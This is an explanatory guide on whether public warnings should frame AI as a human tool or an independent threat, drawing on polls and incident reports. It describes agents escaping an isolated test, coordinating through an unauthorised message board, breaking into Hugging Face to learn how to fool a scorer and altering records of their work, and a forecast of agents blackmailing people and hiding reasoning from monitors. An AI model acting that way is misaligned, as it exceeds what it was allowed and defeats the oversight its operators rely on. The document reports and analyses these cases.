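# Warning the public about AI: human tool or independent threat?

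## The two descriptions of AI danger

Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) describe the danger in two main ways. Some present AI as a tool that people build, own and direct, so the harm comes from what companies, governments or criminals do with it. Others present AI as something that acts by itself and people may fail to control. Anyone warning the public must choose one description or combine them, and the choice may affect whom the audience blames, how frightened it becomes and whether it thinks anything can be done about the danger.

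The historian Yuval Noah Harari told the American television programme *The Daily Show*, "AI is not a tool, it is an agent." Margaryan (2025) quoted the remark in *AI is not an agent*, an article for the Oxford Internet Institute, and replied that AI is a tool and that Harari's way of thinking is "erroneous but increasingly dominant".

Harari distinguishes AI from tools by its ability to make decisions. He told Jiménez Barca (2026), in the *El País* interview *Yuval Noah Harari*, that a tool can be very dangerous and still leave every decision to the person holding it. A person decides whether to use a knife for murder or for making a salad, but a drone carrying an AI weapon could itself choose which building to hit. Harari applied the same distinction to older inventions in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*. He said that the owner of a printing press picks the books and the owner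 of an atom bomb picks the cities, whereas an AI starts to make such choices itself and may in time choose which new AIs to develop. He repeated the argument at Davos in January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026).

Margaryan defines an agent more strictly than Harari does. An agent must act with forethought and intention, and it must regulate its own conduct and reflect on it, which machines currently cannot do. A drone that picked its own target would therefore count as an agent for Harari but not for Margaryan. They also have a factual disagreement about how far present systems choose their own actions and how far future ones will.

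Margaryan also rejects the framing of AI as a collaborator, in which people and machines work together as near equals, because collaboration needs partners of similar standing. That framing is hopeful and not much use as a warning. A warning can still describe AI as a tool. Margaryan, for example, warns that people may come to depend on their tools, and on the logic inside them, in ways that harm their autonomy, privacy and relationships.

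### The terms

Framing means selecting and wording facts so that some causes, judgements and remedies stand out. Suppose a bank's software turns down a woman's loan application. "An AI refused her the loan" and "The bank let a program refuse her the loan" can both be true, but they blame different parties. Tool framing describes AI as something people make, own and use, and its harms as results of human choices. Independent-threat framing describes AI as something that acts on its own and may escape or oppose human control. It relies heavily on agentive language, which presents the AI as the one acting, as in "An AI refused her the loan".

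A text can call AI a tool and still describe it as an independent actor. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026), an analysis of research on generative AI in higher education, compared passages that treated AI as a tool with passages that treated it as an interlocutor, a proxy for the student or a piece of infrastructure. The tool passages had the most verbs with AI as the actor, since descriptions of a tool tend to list what it can do. Academic prose about universities differs greatly from public warnings, but someone writing a leaflet could easily make the same slip by calling AI a tool in the headline and then making it the subject of verbs like "decides", "learns" and "replaces" in every sentence below.

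Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm, as in fraud or a cyberattack. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Loss of control and existential risk are different, though writers often treat them as the same thing. Terrorists who used AI to design a plague could pose an existential risk even if the AI obeyed them. If a trading program's owners could not halt it for an afternoon, that would be a loss of control, but nobody's survival would be at stake. Everyday harms are those people already experience or can easily picture, such as lost jobs or damage to children. Either framing can present them, as in "the chatbot drew the boy in" or "the company designed the chatbot to keep the boy talking".

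Risk communication tells people about a danger so that they can judge it and respond to it. A fear appeal describes a frightening outcome to try to change people's attitudes or behaviour. A flood map is risk communication, but it is less of a fear appeal than a film of a drowned street. Solutions framing presents a danger together with measures that could reduce it.

Efficacy is the belief that a remedy works (response efficacy) and that one can carry it out (self-efficacy). A voter may be sure that compulsory safety testing would help but also sure that one voter cannot bring it about. Because one person can carry out few of the remedies for AI danger, collective efficacy, the belief that a group can achieve its goal by acting together, is especially relevant. Fatalism is the belief that nothing people do will change the outcome.

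### Who acts, and whether the outcome is open

A warning can present either people or AI as the one who acts, and it can present the outcome as either open or settled. All four combinations are possible, so independent-threat framing need not be fatalistic, and tool framing need not leave people in charge.

| | The outcome is open | The outcome is settled |
|---|---|---|
| **People act, using AI** | "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems." | "AI adoption is inevitable." |
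| **AI acts** | "If anyone builds it, everyone dies." | "The machines will outthink us and take over, whatever we do." |

The sentence about delegating decisions comes from *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of principles whose signatories range from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to the political strategist Steve Bannon. The one about machines taking over is an invented example. The other two need more explanation because each at first seems to belong elsewhere in the table.

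"If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about advanced AI for many years. "It" is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In the title's scenario, the deaths are certain once somebody builds it, and no later human decision can prevent them. But the "if" makes this depend on a human choice, and people can decline to build it. Yudkowsky and Soares mean the title as a reason to stop, although a reader who notices only the second half will mistake it for fatalism.

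"AI adoption is inevitable" describes AI as a product that offices and schools take up, rather than as a machine that rebels. Adoption is something people do, but the noun "adoption" lets the sentence leave out who is doing it. "Our managers have decided to adopt AI" would immediately make people ask whether the managers could decide otherwise. In a supplement to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest federation of American trade unions, urged its allies not to concede that adoption is inevitable. It insisted that workers must help decide when and how employers use the technology.

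Harari's view fits the book title. In a London conversation published in The Nerve as *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he said that AI can make decisions by itself, but also that people are still in control and can remain so if they decide well. The host, the journalist Carole Cadwalladr, summed up the evening's message as "nothing is inevitable". *Artificial Intelligence*, a short essay Harari wrote for a bookseller, calls loss of control the main risk and adds that humanity has the wisdom to handle AI if it cooperates. This position is in tension with his other remarks in London, that history has no case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one and that chickens do not control humans. If that argument is right, the outcome is open only until somebody builds a superintelligence, which is why he wants companies to stop racing to build one while they continue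 using existing AI in medicine and transport.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) sets a demanding standard for how much room a message must leave before it counts as open. It analyses one text from each of three camps and finds determinism in all of them: MIRI's account of the extinction risk, the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technological progress, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on harms to marginalised communities. MIRI expects catastrophe unless governments build a worldwide "off switch" for superintelligence. Andreessen celebrates the freedom of entrepreneurs but recognises only one way to prosper, through markets and technology. DAIR holds that communities may refuse a technology, but it expects AI to deepen inequality unless they organise against it.

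Oldenburg and Papyshev call MIRI's narrative "explicitly fatalistic". On the definition above, that is too strong, since a fatalist would see no point in an off switch. But their criticism identifies a real hazard. If a warning offers only one drastic remedy, and readers think governments will never agree to it, those readers may conclude that nothing will help, even though the warning leaves the outcome open. Oldenburg and Papyshev studied three documents and no audiences, so they can show how the wording narrows the options but not how many readers reach that conclusion.

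In practice, people and AI systems usually act together, which complicates the question of who acts. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes a proposal by Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio to treat an AI system as the software plus the people around it. They cautioned that debates about AI risk can confuse the autonomy of machines with the autonomy of the humans who drive the harm. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) goes further, arguing that panic about an autonomous AI hides the decisions of the people behind it and repeats the companies' hype by making the technology sound so powerful. A warning can avoid some of these problems by naming both parties. For example, "The company released a system that it cannot reliably stop" describes a loss of control and identifies who is responsible.

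### Where the public images came from

People imagined artificial beings that could act long before computers existed. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts, traces the idea to Homer's *Iliad*, where loyal golden attendants with minds and voices serve the god Hephaestus. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is the best-known model for stories in which a creation turns on its maker, and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) moved that story into a factory.

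The play *R.U.R.* gave English the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. In it, a company makes artificial workers out of living matter and sells them all over the world, until the workers rebel and exterminate humanity. The play contains both descriptions of AI danger. The robots act for themselves, but the business exists because its founder's nephew wanted to be rich, and the managers regard their products as appliances. Later films such as the *Terminator* series retold the uprising. An analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, presented at the Royal Society workshops, found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI.

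The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the aggressive machines of Western stories with those in Japanese stories, which are more often friends or tools, like the robot cat Doraemon. *Method, Mind, and Morality* also reviews work by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, who examined 30 years of AI coverage in *The New York Times*. They found growing concern about losing control of AI, alongside hope for benefits such as better healthcare.

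In 2023 the idea of AI as an independent threat, familiar from fiction, appeared in public statements by scientists and executives. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It warned of nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". But the letter also treats the danger as a matter of human choice. It uses "out-of-control" to describe the race between the laboratories, and it notes that society has paused other dangerous technologies, such as human cloning.

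Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a 22-word statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement does not specify who or what would cause the extinction. Its comparisons do not settle the question either, because people wage nuclear war but no one causes a natural pandemic. That vagueness probably made it easier for so many people to sign. The press release was more specific, listing malicious use among the immediate risks and separately discussing the possibility that future AIs could threaten human existence.

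By 2026 campaigners were combining both framings in one document. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* treats AI as a human tool when it asks for "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" and for criminal penalties for some company executives. It also asks developers not to build systems that can replicate themselves or resist shutdown, which makes sense only if AI might act against its owners.

### What a warning is meant to do

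A communicator may want to inform people about what could happen and how likely it is, or to raise concern. Raising concern can mean making people more worried or increasing the issue's salience (how high they rank it among important problems). Other aims are to build support for a particular policy or to get people to do something, such as write to a legislator or change how their children use chatbots. A message can succeed at one of these aims and fail at another. For example, a frightening film might worry viewers without informing them, and readers might learn from a careful leaflet but not act on it.

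The people behind the extinction statement described its purpose in several ways. Its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), describes the difficulty of voicing concern about the most severe risks and the hope of opening up discussion. The announcement on the forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed a wish to bring the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions people can voice in public without seeming extreme. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". One sentence signed by famous people suits the aim of making a subject respectable, but it does much less to inform the public, because it tells readers that eminent people are worried without explaining how extinction might happen or how probable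 the signatories think it is.

Polls can cause a similar confusion between aims. The Future of Life Institute (2026) reported that 83% of Americans in its polling agreed that "Humanity must remain in control of AI". This shows broad support for a principle, but it does not measure salience, because a respondent can agree and then not think about AI again for a month. It also does not show that anyone would accept the drawbacks of a particular law. The institute was then launching an advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, with a budget of up to $8 million and a first run in five states. The campaign's stated purpose was to engage Americans who already feel the effects of AI. The 83% figure would be a poor measure of whether it succeeded, because agreement was already high when the advertisements began.

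The 2023 open letter has collected 31,810 signatures, but the leading laboratories did not make the pause it called for. The Future of Life Institute went on to gather signatures in 2025 for a stronger demand, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed the 2025 statement.

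## Check which description is true

A warning has to be accurate before it is worth making persuasive, because people who fear the wrong danger will ask for the wrong protection. Documented evidence can now partly answer whether AI is a tool or an independent threat. Companies run AI as agents, which are systems that carry out long, multi-step tasks with little supervision, and investigators have documented some of what those agents did. The wider question of whether AI is a kind of "alien mind" or something more normal remains open, and The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) put it at the centre of the American debate.

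### The case for calling AI a tool

People choose an AI system's goals and training data, decide who may use it, and own the computers it runs on. Talk of what "the AI" wants can hide this. Margaryan, citing the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, argues that when people appear to hand their agency to machines, they really hand it to whoever designs and controls the machines. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that the usual vocabulary misdirects public concern, and finds broken metaphors in both the panic about rogue minds and the utopian hype. Doctorow (2026), in *LLMs are real, AI is fake*, accepts that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are real, but describes "AI" as a ghost story that people in the industry have scared themselves with.

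Margaryan's case is partly a recommendation to treat AI as a tool that "should remain firmly under human control". A reader can agree with that and still doubt that every present system is under such control. A writer who means "AI ought to stay a tool" but writes "AI is a tool" tells the audience that the problem is already solved.

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor set out a more detailed position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, which they say both utopian and dystopian forecasts do. In other essays they have argued that no threshold of capability will bring sudden effects, and that trying to make a model nobody can misuse is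 like trying to make a computer nobody can use for bad things. If they are right, much of AI safety depends on who has access to a model and what checks surround it, rather than on the model itself.

AI companies' reports about their own work give this view some support. OpenAI said in September 2026 that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system, according to Fortune (2026). More than half of the successful tasks that took its agents between four and eight hours needed a person to step in at least once. In the rest, the agents worked for at least four hours without needing anyone to step in, which is a long time for a tool to run unattended.

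Narayanan and Kapoor have also said where their position might stop applying. In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) held that the framework is correct unless some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. In a note two months later, Narayanan explained why this matters. He expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, while people keep the essential work between tasks that is hard to write down. This human bottleneck lets people oversee the whole process. A research loop that ran entirely without people would remove that means of oversight, and Narayanan thinks regulators would do better to target such a loop than to limit computing power.

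By then both men were writing about incidents that had already happened. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) applied the term "loss of control" to what agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had done, and proposed a position between those of cybersecurity specialists and the AI safety community. A writer who cites them to support the claim that AI can never act against its makers' wishes has misread them.

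### The case for calling AI an independent threat

The claim that AI is an independent threat is about its behaviour, and doesn't depend on AI being conscious or hating people. While pursuing goals through long tasks, some systems do things that their makers neither asked for nor expected.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how companies make AI. Engineers run a training process that adjusts a vast number of internal values until the model scores well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. Nobody can read from those values what the model will try to do in an unfamiliar situation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to natural selection, which favoured ancestors who liked sweet food, which was rich in energy. Their descendants invented sweeteners with almost no energy. Training could similarly leave an AI with aims that earned good scores at the time but later diverged from what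 its makers wanted. A superintelligence with such aims could destroy humanity without malice, by taking the energy and materials that people need to live.

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) starts from the same fact about training. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and readers can weigh the essay's claims separately from any motives the company may have for publishing such a warning. The essay describes AI as "grown more than designed" and large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, in which an AI tries to do the task it is given, from value alignment, in which it keeps to good principles even when its instructions conflict or the setting is new to it. Value alignment is harder to verify because researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will extend its training to new situations.

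OpenAI has mainly checked by reading the reasoning that models write out as they work. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this less and less, partly because models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. He then forecasts that some agents will pursue their own objectives and get people to cooperate by bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing them.

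METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has recorded 44 incidents in which leading companies' agents escaped from a test, made up results or did something their users had not wanted, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The count shows that the problem is not a one-off, but it doesn't measure how often agents misbehave, because nobody has compared it with the number of tasks that went well.

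Many people who hold this view also hold a larger one, which Williams (2026) summarises in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* as three expectations: within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly lead to systems far more capable than the most capable humans, and those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. Williams thinks it would be wrong to dismiss these expectations as the talk of charlatans, because so many well-informed people take them seriously. But METR's 44 incidents are much better evidence that current agents exceed their instructions than that superintelligence is near. A warning can therefore state the misbehaviour as fact, but it should present the arrival of superintelligence as a forecast and say whose forecast it is.

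### AI acts, but people decide whether to build it

A person can believe both that an AI acts and that people are answerable for having made it, as Pachocki does, though writers often treat the two descriptions as rivals. In the same essay that predicts blackmailing agents, Pachocki writes that "we all need to make a conscious choice on how to proceed". He says developers can steer research so that alignment and monitoring keep pace with capability, or they can coordinate to slow down. He wants a combination, with safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce.

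A company can stop training, at least for some weeks after a fright. After the Hugging Face incident, described below, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August 2026. But Pachocki also writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier, though he denies that a great acceleration is the right course for researchers as a whole. A company in that position will feel that it has little choice as long as its rivals carry on, whereas governments that set the same rule for every company have more choice.

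"People can decide not to build it" is accurate, but some people have far more say than others. Most readers of a public warning will never vote on whether to train a model. Company boards, legislators and regulators make that decision, and naming them in the warning helps readers see whom they might influence.

### Losing control without a revolt

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human control through many separate decisions to hand work to AI, none of them intended to give up control. No AI has to rebel or hold a secret aim. A retailer lets AI set prices and choose suppliers because its competitors have cut their costs that way. A ministry lets AI sort benefit claims because the queue is long, and later lets it draft the rules for sorting them. Each decision makes sense to the person making it. After enough of them, the systems run too fast and depend on one another too much for officials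 to follow. A minister who wants to reverse one decision may then find that the staff who knew how to do the work have left.

The process could change politics as well as administration. Governments have always needed soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, so a population could bring a government down by refusing to cooperate. A state with automated surveillance, administration and weapons would depend less on that cooperation.

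Describing AI as a human tool is accurate about the steps, since people take every one of them. But it leads an audience to look for a culprit with a purpose, when the cause may be competition among managers who would each have preferred to go slower. Describing AI as an independent threat better fits the outcome, in which people can no longer correct the systems they live under. But it prepares an audience for an uprising, and people watching for one would pay no attention to the benefits office.

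The argument rests mostly on incentives, and no country has yet gone through the whole process. Narayanan's human bottleneck is a good reason for doubt, because if essential work keeps returning to people, they keep their chances to object. But each of those chances takes time and money, so an organisation under pressure has a reason to remove it. The outcome probably depends on the trade and the law. Hospitals that must have a doctor sign each prescription will keep their bottleneck longer than advertising agencies will. A warning about gradual disempowerment should therefore describe a tendency that rules can restrain, rather than predict a collapse by a particular date.

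### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected hackers using its coding agent to spy on technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group tried to break into about thirty organisations and succeeded with a small number. People picked the targets, built the system that ran the attacks and deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude then carried out 80–90% of the campaign. Anthropic estimates that people stepped in at perhaps only four to six critical decision points per hacking campaign.

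Calling the AI a tool captures the most important fact here, that somebody wanted these organisations' secrets and used AI to steal them. A reader who misses that fact will think of the case as an engineering fault, when it is also a matter for diplomats and the police. But the word "tool" suggests that a person directed every step, and for most of this campaign no one did. The AI made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than any human team could work. Anthropic expects groups with less skill and fewer resources to be able to attempt similar attacks. A description that names only the spies also leaves out Anthropic, whose safeguards they got around.

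Calling the AI an independent threat fits how it carried out the work, but not why the work was done. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Claude had an aim of its own. Anthropic's title calls the campaign "AI-orchestrated", which overstates the AI's role, since people chose the targets and returned to make the critical decisions. Claude also invented login details and claimed to have extracted secrets that were public, and Anthropic regards such errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A fair one-sentence description would be "A state-backed group used AI to do most of the work of spying on about thirty organisations", with a note that the attribution to a state is Anthropic's.

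### The Hugging Face break-in of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It intended each agent to work alone in an isolated test environment. Instead, agents reached the internet, exchanged information through an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

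The agents were mostly trying to pass the test. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, which the test's designers had not intended. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, explains in a summary under the same title that agents soon found a way to produce the answers by cheating, but believed that the automatic scorer would disqualify them for it. The most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. But OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, and the break-in did not improve their results.

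OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". Some agents reasoned that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, then went ahead. One waited until another agent posted "GO", which it took as permission. The agents divided up the work, and some set their own task aside to gather access and information for the group. Describing AI as a passive tool doesn't explain this behaviour, which nobody at OpenAI had asked for.

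The same report is full of human decisions:

- OpenAI ran the tests with weaker safeguards than its public products have, in order to see what the models could do.
- It did not run its system for monitoring the models' reasoning on these tests. The version it now uses would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.
- A team inside OpenAI had noticed an agent using a message board, and others reaching the internet, as early as late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) made this its headline.
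- No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.
- An earlier training run had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, which may have taught the model the habit.

OpenAI later measured how likely a model was to attack infrastructure during the same kind of test. That likelihood could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. This is the best evidence in the case for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that safety does not depend on the model alone.

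Experts immediately disagreed about whether to call the system "rogue". In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, said that the system had cheated to do what it was asked. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant that the model had developed malicious goals. Both spoke before the full reports appeared, and the reports support Hobbhahn's view. OpenAI had asked the agents to exploit a test program, but not to attack another company or interfere with the scoring, and some of the agents had recognised the difference.

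Saying only that "AI agents went rogue" would still mislead. Greenblatt reports that the agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they did try to alter records of their own work to fool the scorer. Some agents refused to join the attack, calling it unethical. The people in charge lost control in the sense that they did not know for days what their system was doing. They regained control once they found out, when OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and began to shut the tests down.

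What the agents did has some independent confirmation, but the account of OpenAI's own failings comes chiefly from OpenAI. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, spent six days at OpenAI's offices reading the agents' messages and reasoning. There was so much to read that they used unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. They took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published, and the agreement excluded its safeguards and its handling of the incident from the inquiry. A writer can reasonably say "OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test that OpenAI was not monitoring properly", but should not suggest that outsiders have examined the second half as closely as the first.

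### The analogy with European settlers

Some defenders of frightening warnings compare humanity with Native Americans when European settlers arrived. They say that telling people their fear of AI is the problem is like telling Native Americans that their fear of the settlers was the problem. The analogy is sound in one respect, because ignoring a dangerous newcomer does not make it safe.

Critics reply that comparing AI to the settlers who came to the Americas understates how much control people have. The settlers came from elsewhere with intentions they had already formed, and Native Americans had no say in whether they came. Companies are still building AI, under laws that people can change, and people can insist on human oversight or refuse to allow certain systems at all. A warning that casts people as a doomed population in an encounter they did not choose may weaken the public pressure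 that could change the result.

The reply is right about where AI comes from, and it is the better argument about systems that do not exist yet. It is weaker on what follows from that, because people can build a system without being able to steer it, as the Hugging Face case shows. Also, not everyone is building AI. For a call-centre worker in Manila, AI does come from elsewhere, and strangers have chosen its purposes.

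Both arguments also simplify the history. Native nations negotiated, made alliances and fought, and their descendants are still here. Some nations held colonial powers back for generations. Yet the analogy depends on Native Americans having been helpless, and people who reply to it tend to concede that nothing Native Americans did could have changed the outcome. At most, the comparison fits the period after someone has built a superintelligence that people cannot control. In a public warning, it is likely to start an argument about colonialism. It would be simpler to write that a system more capable than its makers might be impossible to stop once it exists.

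### Match the description to the danger

To choose a description, ask who wanted the harmful act.

| The danger | Describe it as | Mention as well |
|---|---|---|
| Someone wants the harm and uses AI to cause it, as in the espionage campaign | A tool in that person's hands | How much the AI did without supervision |
| Nobody wanted the act, but an AI did it in the course of a task, as at Hugging Face | An AI acting outside its makers' intentions | Who built it, who ran it and who failed to contain it |
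| People want each step and nobody wants the total, as in gradual disempowerment | A series of human decisions | The pressure behind the decisions, and the rules that could ease it |
| A future superintelligence might pursue aims of its own | An independent threat, presented as a forecast | Who makes the forecast, and who could decide not to build the system |

A danger can move from one row to another. Pachocki expects that a very capable agent ordered to do harm will probably go beyond what its operator intended. If the spies' AI had begun to attack organisations the spies never chose, describing it as a tool would no longer have been enough, though the spies would have been just as guilty. The facts of an incident may also take weeks to emerge, as they did in the summer of 2026. Until then, a writer can report what the system did and who was running it, and leave open why it happened.

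## Find out what the audience already believes

According to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned in September 2026 that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A leaflet that said only that AI might be dangerous would tell most of them what they already think. Worried readers may get more from an explanation of how the danger could arise, a reason to put it ahead of other problems, or something they can do about it. Readers who have never thought about the subject need to hear what the danger is, and those who are sure that nothing will help may need less fear.

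### How worried people are

Americans are more negative than positive about AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found this in all of them. The size of the gap varied, partly because many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. In the Pew Research Center survey that Roser used, 52% were "more concerned than excited" about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer.

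The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adults what effect AI would have on the United States over the next ten years. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that 42% expected a negative effect, 17% a positive one and 32% an equal mixture.

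Britons have grown more worried too. In 2023, the year of the extinction statement, YouGov (2023) found a ten-point rise in the share of Britons who saw AI as a top threat to human survival. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after a week of warnings in September 2026. A warning written for Ohio may not meet the same mood in Lagos. Gault (2026) reports in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that Gallup found wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup named the "Paradox of the Worried West".

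### How the wording changes the figure

Estimates of how many Americans fear extinction from AI range from about a quarter, in the magazine The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), to about three quarters, from Quinnipiac. A survey that the firm Public First ran for *Politico* falls between them, and is described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

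| Poll | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, released 30 September 2026 | How concerned they were that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Public First, 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate, including 17% "almost certain" |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | How likely it is that AI will make humanity extinct | 27% likely |

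Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 3% could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that they are somewhat concerned, tell Public First that the risk is moderate and tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely. YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked Britons on 10 September whether that outcome was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". The same person might hesitate over that question, because they don't expect extinction but think 3% is too high to dismiss as fantasy.

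Quinnipiac's question was also easy to agree with, because people can say AI "could potentially threaten human survival" without thinking that it would succeed. But some of the difference between the polls may reflect a real change in opinion, since The Argument polled voters before the Hugging Face break-in and the other two polled people after it.

YouGov has long asked Americans how concerned they are, "if at all", about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". The words "if at all" make it easier to say no, but the question still suggests the danger, so people who had never thought of it must react on the spot. When YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, 46% said they were concerned.

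Results also vary among surveys that ask whether AI is "likely" to wipe out humanity. In another survey that year, YouGov listed nine possible causes of human extinction, and 44% of Americans called AI at least somewhat likely to cause it, compared with 27% in The Argument's survey three years later. But 70% said the same of nuclear weapons and 62% of an act of God. AI ranked third from the bottom, above only a worldwide inability to have children and an alien invasion. Many people will apparently agree that almost anything might end the world, so a figure for AI is more informative when the same people have also rated other dangers.

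### Who is worried

National averages can mislead a writer addressing one political side. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI could end humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was 44% among conservatives. A writer can therefore often assume that liberal readers have this fear, but not that conservative readers do.

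The gap between the parties looks wider when the question asks for a stronger view. In the AP-NORC poll, majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought AI was developing too fast. But in an Economist/YouGov poll of Americans on 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats and only 29% of Republicans said the risks were very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

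The gap between the parties also seems to be recent. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults in which 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans rated AI as very or extremely risky for society. When YouGov asked in early 2026 about any technology ending the human race, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. President Trump has since dismissed warnings of extinction, which may have given some of his supporters a reason to discount them.

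People who use AI are less worried than non-users on some questions and more worried on others. In the topline report of Annenberg's June and July 2026 survey, 54% of non-users expected AI to harm the country over the next decade, against 29% of heavy users. Yet in YouGov's 2023 survey of extinction threats, 63% of those who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of those who never used them. A regular user may like the product and still fear where the technology is going. Such users may also overestimate how well they understand it. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), the researcher Ognyanova says that use seems to raise confidence considerably faster than knowledge.

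Age matters as well. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that young adults' concern has kept rising. But a writer can't work out an audience's fears from its demographics. When Clearer Thinking tried to predict concern about AI from such characteristics, its model explained only 8% of the variation. A writer would probably learn more by asking twenty members of the intended audience than by looking up their age group.

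### Concern is not the same as salience

In a poll by The Argument, 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely (25% of all voters) did not name AI among their top two.

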